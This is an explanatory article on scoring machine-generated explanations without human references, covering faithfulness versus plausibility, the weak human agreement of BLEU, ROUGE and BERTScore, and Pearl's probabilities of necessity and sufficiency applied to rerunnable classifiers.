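# Scoring Machine-Generated Explanations Without Human-Written References

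## What is being scored, and why is there often no correct explanation to compare with?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced its output. Its methods produce many kinds of explanation, such as words marked in a text, a list of the factors behind a loan refusal, or a sentence or two of justification. Some of these explanations are wrong, so researchers need a way to score them. The natural way is to measure how much each one differs from a correct explanation. For most models in real use, nobody has a correct explanation, and more money would not solve the problem. People need explanations because they don't know the model's internal reasoning, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of evaluation methods, points out that a correct explanation requires that knowledge.

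In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied four standard explanation methods to a single prediction of diabetes by a neural network, and the results disagreed. One method counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, another as evidence for it. Without a correct explanation to compare them with, we can't tell which is right. They also cite a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, one in three of which offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

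### Model, input, prediction, explanation

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a model as a function f that maps an input x to a prediction ŷ = f(x). In practice, a classifier computes a probability for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest one. The hat distinguishes the prediction, which can be wrong, from the true label y. An explanation is whatever accompanies ŷ and is offered as the reason the model produced it.

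Take an invented classifier of film reviews. Its input is "(S1) The plot drags. (S2) The acting is superb. (S3) I would watch it again." Its output is "positive" when the probability of that label is at least 0.5. Someone has also run it on every shorter version of the review:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| S1 + S2 + S3 (full text) | 0.92 |
| S1 + S2 | 0.86 |
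| S1 + S3 | 0.81 |
| S2 + S3 | 0.97 |
| S1 alone | 0.10 |
| S2 alone | 0.94 |
| S3 alone | 0.90 |

The explanation that comes with the prediction is S2 or, put as a sentence, "the reviewer praises the acting".

### The forms an explanation can take

S2 on its own is a highlight explanation, which is a selection of parts of the input, such as words, sentences or features. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of explanations, reports that researchers want a highlight to be short and to be enough by itself to support the prediction. On a stricter view, it should also be complete, so that the leftover text no longer supports the prediction. In one of the survey's examples, a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will waste no more words on it. Those two quoted words are enough to support "negative", but they are not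 complete, because the rest of the sentence is still hostile. S2 is also incomplete, because S1 and S3 still come out positive at 0.81 without it.

Most highlights come from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several. One deletes or masks each word in turn and records the change in output. Another computes gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. A third fits a simple, readable model that imitates the original model on inputs similar to the one being explained.

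A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have produced a different output. If only deletions are allowed, the film review has exactly one such explanation. No single deletion changes the label, but deleting both S2 and S3 does, by lowering the probability to 0.10.

A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences and isn't limited to the words of the input. It is the only form that can supply a missing fact. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a race dog running on a track, paired with the claim that the dog is running around its yard. The explanation is that a race track "is not usually in someone's yard", which can't be expressed by marking words in the two sentences.

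A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own output, usually in free text. An explanation generated after the answer cannot have caused it. If the explanation comes first, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, the answer at least formally depends on it. Sun warns that even a coherent chain of steps may be a justification after the fact.

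### Gold explanations and who writes them

A gold explanation is one that a person has written or marked and that researchers treat as the correct answer. Software can score a new explanation by how closely it resembles the gold one, either by counting shared words (BLEU and ROUGE) or by comparing word representations (BERTScore).

The best-known large collection of human-written explanations is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which builds on some 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw each pair with its label, marked the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. Checks in the browser rejected explanations that were under three words or copied directly from the input. Each training pair received one explanation,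 and each validation or test pair received three.

The resulting explanations are useful, but less reliable than the word "gold" suggests. Camburu and colleagues graded a random 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% where the second sentence follows from the first. They also had to collect 11% of the explanations again because a filter flagged them as doing little more than repeating the two sentences. A small number of people must have written a large share of the explanations, since Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), reports that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 each, with a standard deviation of 403. (The paper gives the average as 860, which would mean more than five million explanations.)

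### Why most applications have none

The most obvious reason reference explanations are often missing is the cost of having people write them. e-SNLI took thousands of workers to cover one task. Almost every dataset in Wiegreffe and Marasović's survey was in English. A bank or hospital with its own model and records would have to collect explanations from scratch.

Reference explanations are even scarcer when writing them requires expertise. Few people can explain why a clinical trial supports a claim, and their time is expensive. The survey lists 995 expert-annotated instances for SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, against roughly 569,000 for e-SNLI, whose explanations require only everyday knowledge. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets of court cases, neither of which had gold explanations.

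One answer can have several good reasons, a problem that more money and experts would not solve. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and everyday knowledge. For 613 of the items (61.2%), people explaining the same label gave more than one kind of reason. Even annotators who marked the same words could have different reasons. In one item, two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one meant that people do not usually wear the two together, while the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

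Even the same person can give different reasons for the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators judge the same claims twice, once against a text and once against an image, and compared 850 pairs of their explanations. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. In 234, the label stayed the same and the reason stayed roughly the same. The items were chosen because the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and image, so the proportion of changed reasons will be lower elsewhere. Still, the result weakens the case for marking a model down because its reason differs from the recorded one.

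The last reason is the most serious, and I would put it ahead of cost: a person's reasons need not be the model's.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between two meanings of "ground truth" for an explanation. It can mean what makes the label correct, or what caused the model's output, "even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations". The e-SNLI workers, who were shown the correct label, explained what made it correct.

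A model's reasons for a prediction can differ from the reasons a person would give. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that told Christian from atheist documents with 94% accuracy, largely by words in the message headers such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". They also cite a model that reached 67% on the sentence-pair task with only the second sentence as input. A gold explanation for such a pair compares the two sentences, which the model could not do. Scoring against a human reference would therefore give a low score to an accurate explanation of either model's predictions and a high score to a false but sensible one.

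Rawal and colleagues object more generally that a reference fixed for each input doesn't depend on the model being examined. Suppose two classifiers both label the film review positive, the first because of S2 and the second because of S3. A gold highlight of S2 is then wrong for the second classifier, however carefully someone chose it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers had often confused the two, and illustrates the problem with a hypothetical system that colours parts of the input to mark their supposed importance. The system colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when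 it is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they accept the right answers, reject the wrong ones and do better at their task. But every explanation is unfaithful, because the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings nor human gold labels. Both bias the result towards what people think the model should have done, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a reader who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty. Resemblance to a gold explanation is still a reasonable measure of plausibility, and Wiegreffe and Marasović describe its use for highlights in this way.

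*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation across models between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and one measure of faithfulness, with larger models tending to produce better explanations. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. Sun, however, reports that explanations made of paired text spans showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one standard test of faithfulness. Even a dependable correlation across models would be little help to someone who has to rely on one particular explanation.

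The distinction matters for self-explanations because language models learn from human writing and are good at sounding reasonable. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that if people and language models solve a task differently, a model that imitates human explanations may reveal little about its own decision.

### Two questions that need no reference

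Anyone who can run the model can check whether the output changes when the reasons change. They do this with an intervention, which means deliberately changing the input and running the model again. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the importance of a part of the input as the output on the full input minus the output without that part. For the film review, this gives 0.92 − 0.97 = −0.05 for S1, 0.92 − 0.81 = 0.11 for S2 and 0.92 − 0.86 = 0.06 for S3. S2 matters most, which supports the explanation, although removing S2 does not change the label.

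Free-text explanations are harder to test because their words may not appear in the input. For example, "the reviewer praises the acting" can't be deleted from a review that doesn't contain those words. Siegel and colleagues get around this by inserting a word into the input. If the word changes the prediction, a faithful explanation should mention it.

How much uncertainty does the explanation remove? This question concerns someone who does not yet know the label, either a human reader or a second model standing in for one. Entropy measures how uncertain that reader is. If the reader gives each label k a probability p_k, the entropy is

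H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats when two labels each have probability 0.5, and zero when one label is certain.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another, on average. For an explanation E and a label Y, it is I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E), where H(Y | E) is the average entropy of Y that remains once the reader knows E. Mutual information is zero when the explanation and the label are independent.

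The calculation is simpler for a single case. Suppose a reader gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, then learns that the reviewer praises the acting and raises it to 0.9. If the true label is "positive", the explanation has supplied ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nats. If it is "negative", the reader's belief in the true label has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 nats. If a belief of 0.9 is right nine times in ten, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats, which equals the fall in entropy from 0.693 to 0.325.

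Neither calculation needs a gold explanation, and the two can give different results. A reader told only that "the review is positive" gains the full 0.693 nats, more than the praise of the acting supplied, without being given a reason.

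## How well do BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore judge an explanation when a reference exists?

When researchers have reference explanations, they often score new ones by how closely the texts match. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) applies BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, among other measures, to explanations from large language models. Sun uses BERTScore and a standard implementation of BLEU to estimate how plausible an explanation would seem to a reader. BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, where a good output has to carry much the same content as the reference, but a good explanation can give an entirely different reason from the reference.

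### How the scores work

BLEU counts the n-grams, or sequences of n words, that a candidate text shares with a reference, usually for n from one to four. For each length, the precision p_n is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Suppose the reference is "The reviewer praises the acting" and the candidate is "the the the the the". Clipping lowers the single-word precision from 5/5 to 2/5, because the reference contains "the" only twice.

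Precision alone would favour very short texts. The candidate "the acting" has perfect precision for one-word and two-word sequences, although it leaves out most of the reference. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ w_n ln p_n).

The weights w_n are normally 1/4 each. BP is 1 if the candidate's length c is greater than the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. For "the acting", c is 2 and r is 5, so BP is exp(−1.5) = 0.22. The rest of the formula is a geometric mean of the precisions, so a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. Short explanations often share no four-word sequence with the reference, so many implementations smooth the counts, for example by adding one to both the matches and the total for every sequence length above one.

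ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-1 as the number of matching words, again with clipping, divided by the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the reference's. Papers often report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

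Here are three candidates scored against "The reviewer praises the acting":

| Candidate | BLEU-4, unsmoothed | BLEU-4, smoothed | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer condemns the acting | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strong performances won the critic over | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The acting praises the reviewer | 0 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The first candidate shares four of its five words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 4/5 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.80. The second shares only "the", so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1/5 and its F1 is 0.18. Unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero for all three because none shares a three-word sequence with the reference. Only the second candidate is an acceptable explanation, but it ranks last on every score that differs among the three.

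BERTScore is designed to credit different words with similar meanings. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the tokens are. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the candidate and the most similar token in the reference. Recall is the same average taken over the reference tokens, each matched to the most similar candidate token, and F1 combines the two. The matching is greedy, meaning that several tokens can be matched to the same token.

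BERTScore can match "critic" with "reviewer" and "performances" with "acting". But it can also match "condemns" with "praises", because the two verbs appear in similar sentences and tend to have similar embeddings. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the four shared words match at 0.95 and the two verbs at 0.80. The contradiction then scores (4 × 0.95 + 0.80)/5 = 0.92.

METEOR is a word-matching score that also counts shared stems and synonyms as matches and penalises scrambled word order. BLEURT is a language model trained to predict how a person would rate a text against a reference.

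### Agreement with human readers

Researchers usually test these metrics by comparing their scores with people's ratings of the same explanations. Human ratings have problems too, but a metric used in their place should at least agree with them.

Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, ran what was then the largest such test. Four models answered questions about images, or judged whether a sentence fitted an image, and explained their answers. From each of three datasets, the researchers took 300 items per model that the model had answered correctly, and gave each one to three annotators. The annotators had to solve the task themselves before they rated, on a four-step scale, whether the explanation justified the answer. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who had got the answer wrong, which left 3,566 rated explanations. They then computed Spearman correlations, which are 1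 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Metric | VCR | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.373 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.399 | 0.238 |
| BLEURT | 0.128 | 0.208 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| METEOR | 0.113 | 0.186 | 0.438 | 0.288 |
| BERTScore | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.431 | 0.293 |

BERTScore had the highest overall correlation with the human ranking, 0.293, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in that ranking. Correlations were much higher on VQA-X, where the questions are simple and many of the explanations are easy to guess. They were lowest on VCR, which asks about scenes from films and often requires speculation. On VCR, none of the n-gram metrics BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr had a significant correlation at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.001.

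Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR's speculative questions allow more ways to explain the same answer. In their example of a question about whether a girl is happy, one person might point to her big smile and another to the goal her team has just scored. Both explanations are right but share almost no words.

Bad references could also lower the correlations. When annotators rated the reference explanations, 17% of the ratings for e-SNLI-VE were "no" or "weak no", against 12% for VCR. But BLEU and ROUGE did worse on VCR despite its better references, so bad references can't be the main reason for the difference between the two datasets.

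In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared whole models on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. The models in their human study scored from 18.8 to 29.0 in BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) and from −0.82 to −0.51 in BLEURT. These gaps are large by the field's standards, but people's ratings of the explanations did not reflect them.

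One of their examples helps show why. In the first sentence, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the second, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One model explained the contradiction with "Happy people are not angry people." Another wrote "a man can not be playing and a mime at the same time". The long gold explanation lists both differences. Measured against it, ROUGE-1 F1 works out at 0.28 for the first explanation, which is clear, and 0.39 for the second, which is garbled.

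Schuff and colleagues included BLEURT because Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, had found that embedding-based metrics, and BLEURT in particular, correlated with human ratings more strongly than word-overlap metrics did. That advantage doesn't seem to hold reliably across datasets. In the e-ViL results, BLEURT did better than BLEU on two datasets but worse on VQA-X. Even the 2020 paper that introduced WT5, the model with the highest BLEU score in the e-SNLI comparison, noted that BLEU measures the quality of explanations only loosely.

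These studies are dated. Some of the explanations in e-ViL came from systems built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and annotators marked between 7% and 14% of each system's explanations as nonsensical. A metric can gain some correlation simply by ranking nonsense last. Current models rarely write nonsense, so the old correlations may well overstate how well the metrics work now.

More recent comparisons on related kinds of text are no more encouraging. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested the metrics on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Peer reviews are probably the closest of these to explanations, since a reviewer has to justify a verdict. On one set of reviews, the correlation with human ratings was −0.33 for BLEU, −0.24 for ROUGE-L and −0.13 for BERTScore, so reviews that people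 rated higher tended to get lower scores. On another set, it was 0.26 for BLEU, 0.17 for ROUGE-L and slightly negative for BERTScore. On medical answers, all three correlations were between 0.12 and 0.17.

*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) looked at comments that tell programmers what is wrong with a change to their code. BLEU correlated at 0.22 with human scores, and the best of several newer embedding models reached 0.38. In *BALSAM* (2025), which covers a wide range of tasks in Arabic, BLEU and ROUGE correlated very poorly with human judgement. BERTScore did better, but its average correlation was also low.

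### Removing or reversing information

A metric can correlate with human ratings and still miss specific flaws, so Xu and colleagues also deliberately altered texts and measured how the scores changed. The figures below are for one set of peer-grading reports. Each is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation.

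| Change to the text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.19 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Compress to a small fraction of the length | −2.18 | −2.43 | +0.19 |
| Reverse the verdict | +0.63 | +0.28 | −0.06 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +0.68 | +0.47 | −0.02 |
| Add meaningless filler | +0.41 | +0.48 | +0.10 |

A good metric should fall clearly in the first three rows and should not rise in the last two. BERTScore barely changed in any row, even when the text had lost half its sentences. BLEU and ROUGE-L fell under severe compression, as expected of scores that depend so heavily on length and recall, but they rose when the report reached the opposite conclusion.

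The wrong verdict is unlikely to raise the scores by itself. Rephrasing a report without changing its meaning raised BLEU by about the same amount, so the new wording probably caused the rise and the reversed verdict made little difference. That is still a problem for scoring explanations, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, as in "The reviewer praises the acting" and "The reviewer condemns the acting".

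The effects also vary widely between datasets. Rephrasing raised ROUGE-L on these reports but lowered it on all six other datasets, in one case by almost two standard deviations. Two explanation methods could therefore get very different ROUGE-L scores just because their writing styles differ.

### What better metrics and references can fix

Poor agreement with human readers is at least partly a practical problem, and one remedy is to add references. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in any reference. If "Strong acting won over the critic" becomes a second reference in the film example, the single-word precision of "Strong performances won the critic over" rises from 1/6 to 5/6. The contradiction's precision stays at 4/5, because an extra reference can't remove matches.

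Chang and colleagues offer the best recent evidence in BLEU's favour. They used 889 chatbot requests, each with two replies and a record of which one a person preferred, and had language models write the references. The preferred reply had the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time with five references, and over 72% of the time with a single reference from a strong model. Always choosing the longer reply matched the person's preference 65.1% of the time, and a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model matched it 76.7% of the time. With a single reference from a weak model, BLEU matched it only 60.9% of the time, so the quality of the references seems to matter more than their number.

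This result is impressive for such a crude method, but it concerns general requests. In a separate comparison with the trained models' choices, BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because equivalent answers to such questions can look very different. Equivalent explanations can also look very different.

When a language model writes the references, a metric may reward a candidate for sounding like that model. *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025), a paper on explaining recommendations, reports that a baseline system scored high on ROUGE largely because it had generated the "golden" reference explanations itself. Human raters preferred the competing system despite its lower ROUGE score, mainly because its explanations were more accurate and better suited to the individual user.

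Researchers can also compare claims instead of matching words. In one of Xu and colleagues' metrics, a language model splits the reference into claims and checks whether the candidate supports each one. The metric then subtracts the candidate's support for claims from an unrelated reference, which removes credit for generic remarks. The score fell in 34 of 37 tests that removed or corrupted information, and none of 30 attempts to inflate it succeeded. Its correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 across datasets, well short of close agreement.

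Another approach is to train the metric on people's judgements of explanations, as *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers* (2024) does. Newer metrics still need testing on the task they will be used for. In his bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) examined four that compare a fact-checking explanation with the evidence. He had a language model explain its verdicts on claims, including 350 that journalists had already checked, and then added one to three irrelevant or unsupported sentences to the explanations. None of the four metrics reliably detected the additions. One of them, G-Eval, has a language model score explanations from 1 to 5, and its average scores for explanations of right and wrong verdicts differed by only 0.13.

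### What they cannot fix

Even a metric that agreed perfectly with human readers would give us no information about why the model made its prediction.

A reference-based metric compares only the candidate text with the reference text, so its score doesn't depend on the model being explained. If the two film-review classifiers described earlier both come with the explanation "The reviewer praises the acting", and the reference says the same, both explanations get a perfect score, although only one classifier relied on the acting. More references or better embeddings would still give both explanations the same score, because their texts are identical.

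A reference can describe the model if its author has studied the model. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) came close to such a case in *How good is my story?*. They started from SHAP, which gives each input feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. Language models turned the resulting tables into short narratives, and the researchers wrote 60 narratives as references. In a further test, they reversed the order of importance and the signs in the tables before the language models saw them, so that the narratives said roughly the opposite.

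BLEURT fell by 0.009 to 0.025 from just above 0.5. Scores on a direct check of whether each narrative gave the features the right sign fell from above 0.96 to between 0.15 and 0.31. The narratives still mentioned the same features and used much the same vocabulary, so a general similarity score changed little. A better metric could presumably do more with these references. But the references are only as accurate as the SHAP tables behind them, and checking whether a SHAP table describes the model correctly again means judging an explanation without a reference.

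### Where text overlap is still useful

The strongest argument for these metrics is that they take little time and money to run. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU was up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter model they compared it with. Kayser and colleagues showed that the metrics are weak, but still used a combination of them to choose training settings because paying people to rate the output of every setting would have been far too expensive.

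Text-overlap scores are also repeatable. BLEU always gives the same number for the same texts if everyone uses the same implementation. Schuff and colleagues calculated a BLEU score of 29.0 for WT5's explanations, but WT5's developers had reported 33.7 using different software.

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are easy to compute and repeatable, and they can catch gross failures. When Xu and colleagues replaced answers with answers to different questions, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all fell by roughly one to two standard deviations. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) uses ROUGE for a similar check, to confirm that its edited explanations have kept the important information and haven't drifted into unrelated text. It relies on human ratings, rather than higher ROUGE scores, to judge which explanations are better. *Tell Me Why* (2024), which explains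 verdicts on public health claims, also reports both ROUGE and human ratings, but notes that automatic scores and human ratings of explanations generally correlate poorly.

The metrics are most defensible when the task is to reproduce a known text. For example, a lender might have to give its reasons for refusing a loan in wording that its lawyers have approved. Even a fluent paraphrase would then be a mistake, so it would be right for a score to penalise every departure from the reference.

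## What do "probability of necessity" and "probability of sufficiency" mean?

Researchers who change an input and rerun the model often report the results as a "probability of necessity" and a "probability of sufficiency". The names come from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation, but other researchers have used them for different quantities. These quantities can differ widely on the same data, so readers need to know which one a paper computed.

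### Pearl's definitions

Let x mean that a possible cause is present and y that the effect occurs, with x′ and y′ for their absence. "y under x" means that the effect would occur if someone made the cause present and left everything else alone. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, defines three quantities:

PN = P(y′ under x′ | x, y)

PS = P(y under x | x′, y′)

PNS = P(y under x and y′ under x′)

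The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that, when the cause and the effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that, when neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the effect. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability, across all cases, that the effect would occur with the cause and not without it.

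PS leaves out every case in which the cause was actually present because, Pearl argues, producing an effect means bringing it about where it was missing. The test therefore has to start with both the cause and the effect absent.

Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. The oxygen in a room was necessary for the fire that broke out there, but it explains little, because rooms full of oxygen rarely catch fire. A shot from 1,000 metres away is unlikely to kill anyone, but if it does hit and kill someone, it explains the death.

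PN can also be 0 when PS is 1. In another of Pearl's examples, two perfectly accurate riflemen shoot a prisoner on their captain's order. Neither shot was necessary, since the other would have killed the prisoner anyway, so PN is 0 for each man. If the captain had given no order and one of the men had fired regardless, the prisoner would still have died, so PS is 1.

### Why population data usually give only a range

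Suppose a lottery decides which patients take a drug. Of those who take it, 80% get a rash, against 30% of the others, so P(y|x) = 0.8 and P(y|x′) = 0.3. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who made the opposite choice, but each patient must belong to one of four types:

| Gets a rash | Share if PNS is as low as possible | Share if PNS is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 30% | 10% |
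| Only with the drug | 50% | 70% |
| Only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| Never | 20% | 0% |

Both columns produce rashes in 80% of patients with the drug and 30% without it. PNS is the share who get a rash only with the drug, so the trial shows only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, give the general rule for a trial like this one:

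max(0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y|x), P(y′|x′)).

These bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. The corresponding ranges are 0.625 to 0.875 for PN and 0.714 to 1 for PS.

A larger trial would not help, as Pearl shows with a bet on a fair coin, which the player wins half the time whether he calls heads or tails. If the bet pays out when the call matches the coin, a player who won by calling heads would have lost by calling tails, so PN and PS are both 1, and PNS is 1/2. If the bookmaker instead ignores the call and pays out whenever the coin lands heads, the win rates are the same but all three quantities are 0, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing the payout rule.

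Two conditions together reduce the range to a single number. Exogeneity means that P(y under x) = P(y|x) and P(y under x′) = P(y|x′). In the example, patients who took the drug must not have been more or less prone to rashes than the others to begin with, which the lottery ensures. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the effect, so no patient gets a rash only without the drug. If both hold,

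PNS = P(y|x) − P(y|x′) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5,

PN = PNS / P(y|x) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625,

PS = PNS / P(y′|x′) = 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714.

Without monotonicity, these are only the lowest possible values.

Pearl applied the formulas to leukaemia deaths among children exposed to fallout from nuclear tests. Of about 69,000 children with high exposure, 30 died, against 16 of about 59,000 with low exposure. This gives a PN of roughly 0.375 but a PS of only 0.00016, because even exposed children rarely developed leukaemia. The calculation assumes monotonicity, which here means that radiation never protected a child. Monotonicity is often hard to defend, and Pearl cites the objection that doctors also use radiation to treat cancer.

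When people choose whether to take a drug, exogeneity usually fails. PN could then be anywhere from 0 to 1 given only a trial or only records of people's own choices. Combining the two can sometimes determine PN, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a patient's death. In the trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% died without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died.

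Based on the trial, 1.4% of all patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users who died already make up that 1.4% (28 out of 2,000), so no user would have died without the drug. PN is therefore 1, meaning the drug killed the patient. Applying the formula for PN to the trial figures alone would have given (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125.

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get single numbers by assuming that what would happen to a case with the cause is independent of what would happen without it. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes with a table of probabilities for each variable, given its direct causes. Without the assumption, these tables, like the trial, generally determine only a range for PN and PS. With it, if the drug is the rash's only direct cause in the diagram, PN is P(y′|x′) = 0.7, PS is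 P(y|x) = 0.8 and PNS is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

They consider this assumption reasonable when the network includes all the direct causes, but not when a hidden factor affects the outcome both with and without the cause. Sensitive skin could be such a factor here. The assumption also implies that the drug prevents a rash in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of patients, which conflicts with monotonicity.

Most of this theory assumes causes and effects with two values, but a classifier may have dozens of labels. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds for any number of values, and *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) reports a proof that such bounds are sharp. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how incomplete knowledge of the causes can narrow these bounds.

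### When the "world" is a model that can be run again

A classifier can process the same review with and without a sentence, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. If the classifier is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), the second run shows what the output would have been without the sentence. The question behind PN then has a yes-or-no answer for a single review, and answering it requires neither bounds nor an assumption of monotonicity.

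In the film review from earlier, S2 praises the acting and S3 expresses the wish to watch the film again. Removing S2 doesn't change the label, so S2 was not necessary. To test Pearl's sufficiency, we need a text without S2 that was labeled negative. The only one in the table is S1 alone, which scores 0.10. Adding S2 raises the score to 0.86, so S2 was sufficient. S3 was also sufficient but not necessary, so the two sentences are like the two riflemen.

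How to define "without S2" is an open question. Deleting the sentence could give a different output from replacing it with a neutral remark or a complaint about the acting, so any result about necessity depends on the alternative chosen.

Language models often choose their words partly by chance, which brings back some of the earlier uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "positive" with probability 0.8 when a review contains the praise and 0.3 when it doesn't. If each run uses fresh random numbers, the two answers are independent and PN is 0.7, as under Galhotra and Halpern's assumption. If both runs instead use the same random number between 0 and 1, and the model answers "positive" whenever that number is below its probability of doing so, then adding the praise can never turn a positive answer negative, so monotonicity holds and PN is 0.625. The problem doesn't arise if the model always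 gives its most probable answer.

Even when a model is deterministic, its inputs and outputs may not show how it produced a result. Pearl describes a light that comes on when either of two switches is on, but turning on switch 1 also disconnects switch 2. When both are on, only switch 1 powers the light, yet PN and PS are the same for both switches because they depend only on inputs and outputs. A classifier could likewise ignore S3 whenever S2 is present, and a test based only on its labels might not reveal this.

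Some work on text still needs assumptions because it studies a process that nobody can rerun. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies Pearl's quantities to the words that determine a text's label in the data. In its example, a reviewer dislikes a beer because of its aroma, but comments on its taste predict the rating almost as well, since the two usually go together. A highlight chosen only for how well it predicts the rating could therefore cite the wrong words.

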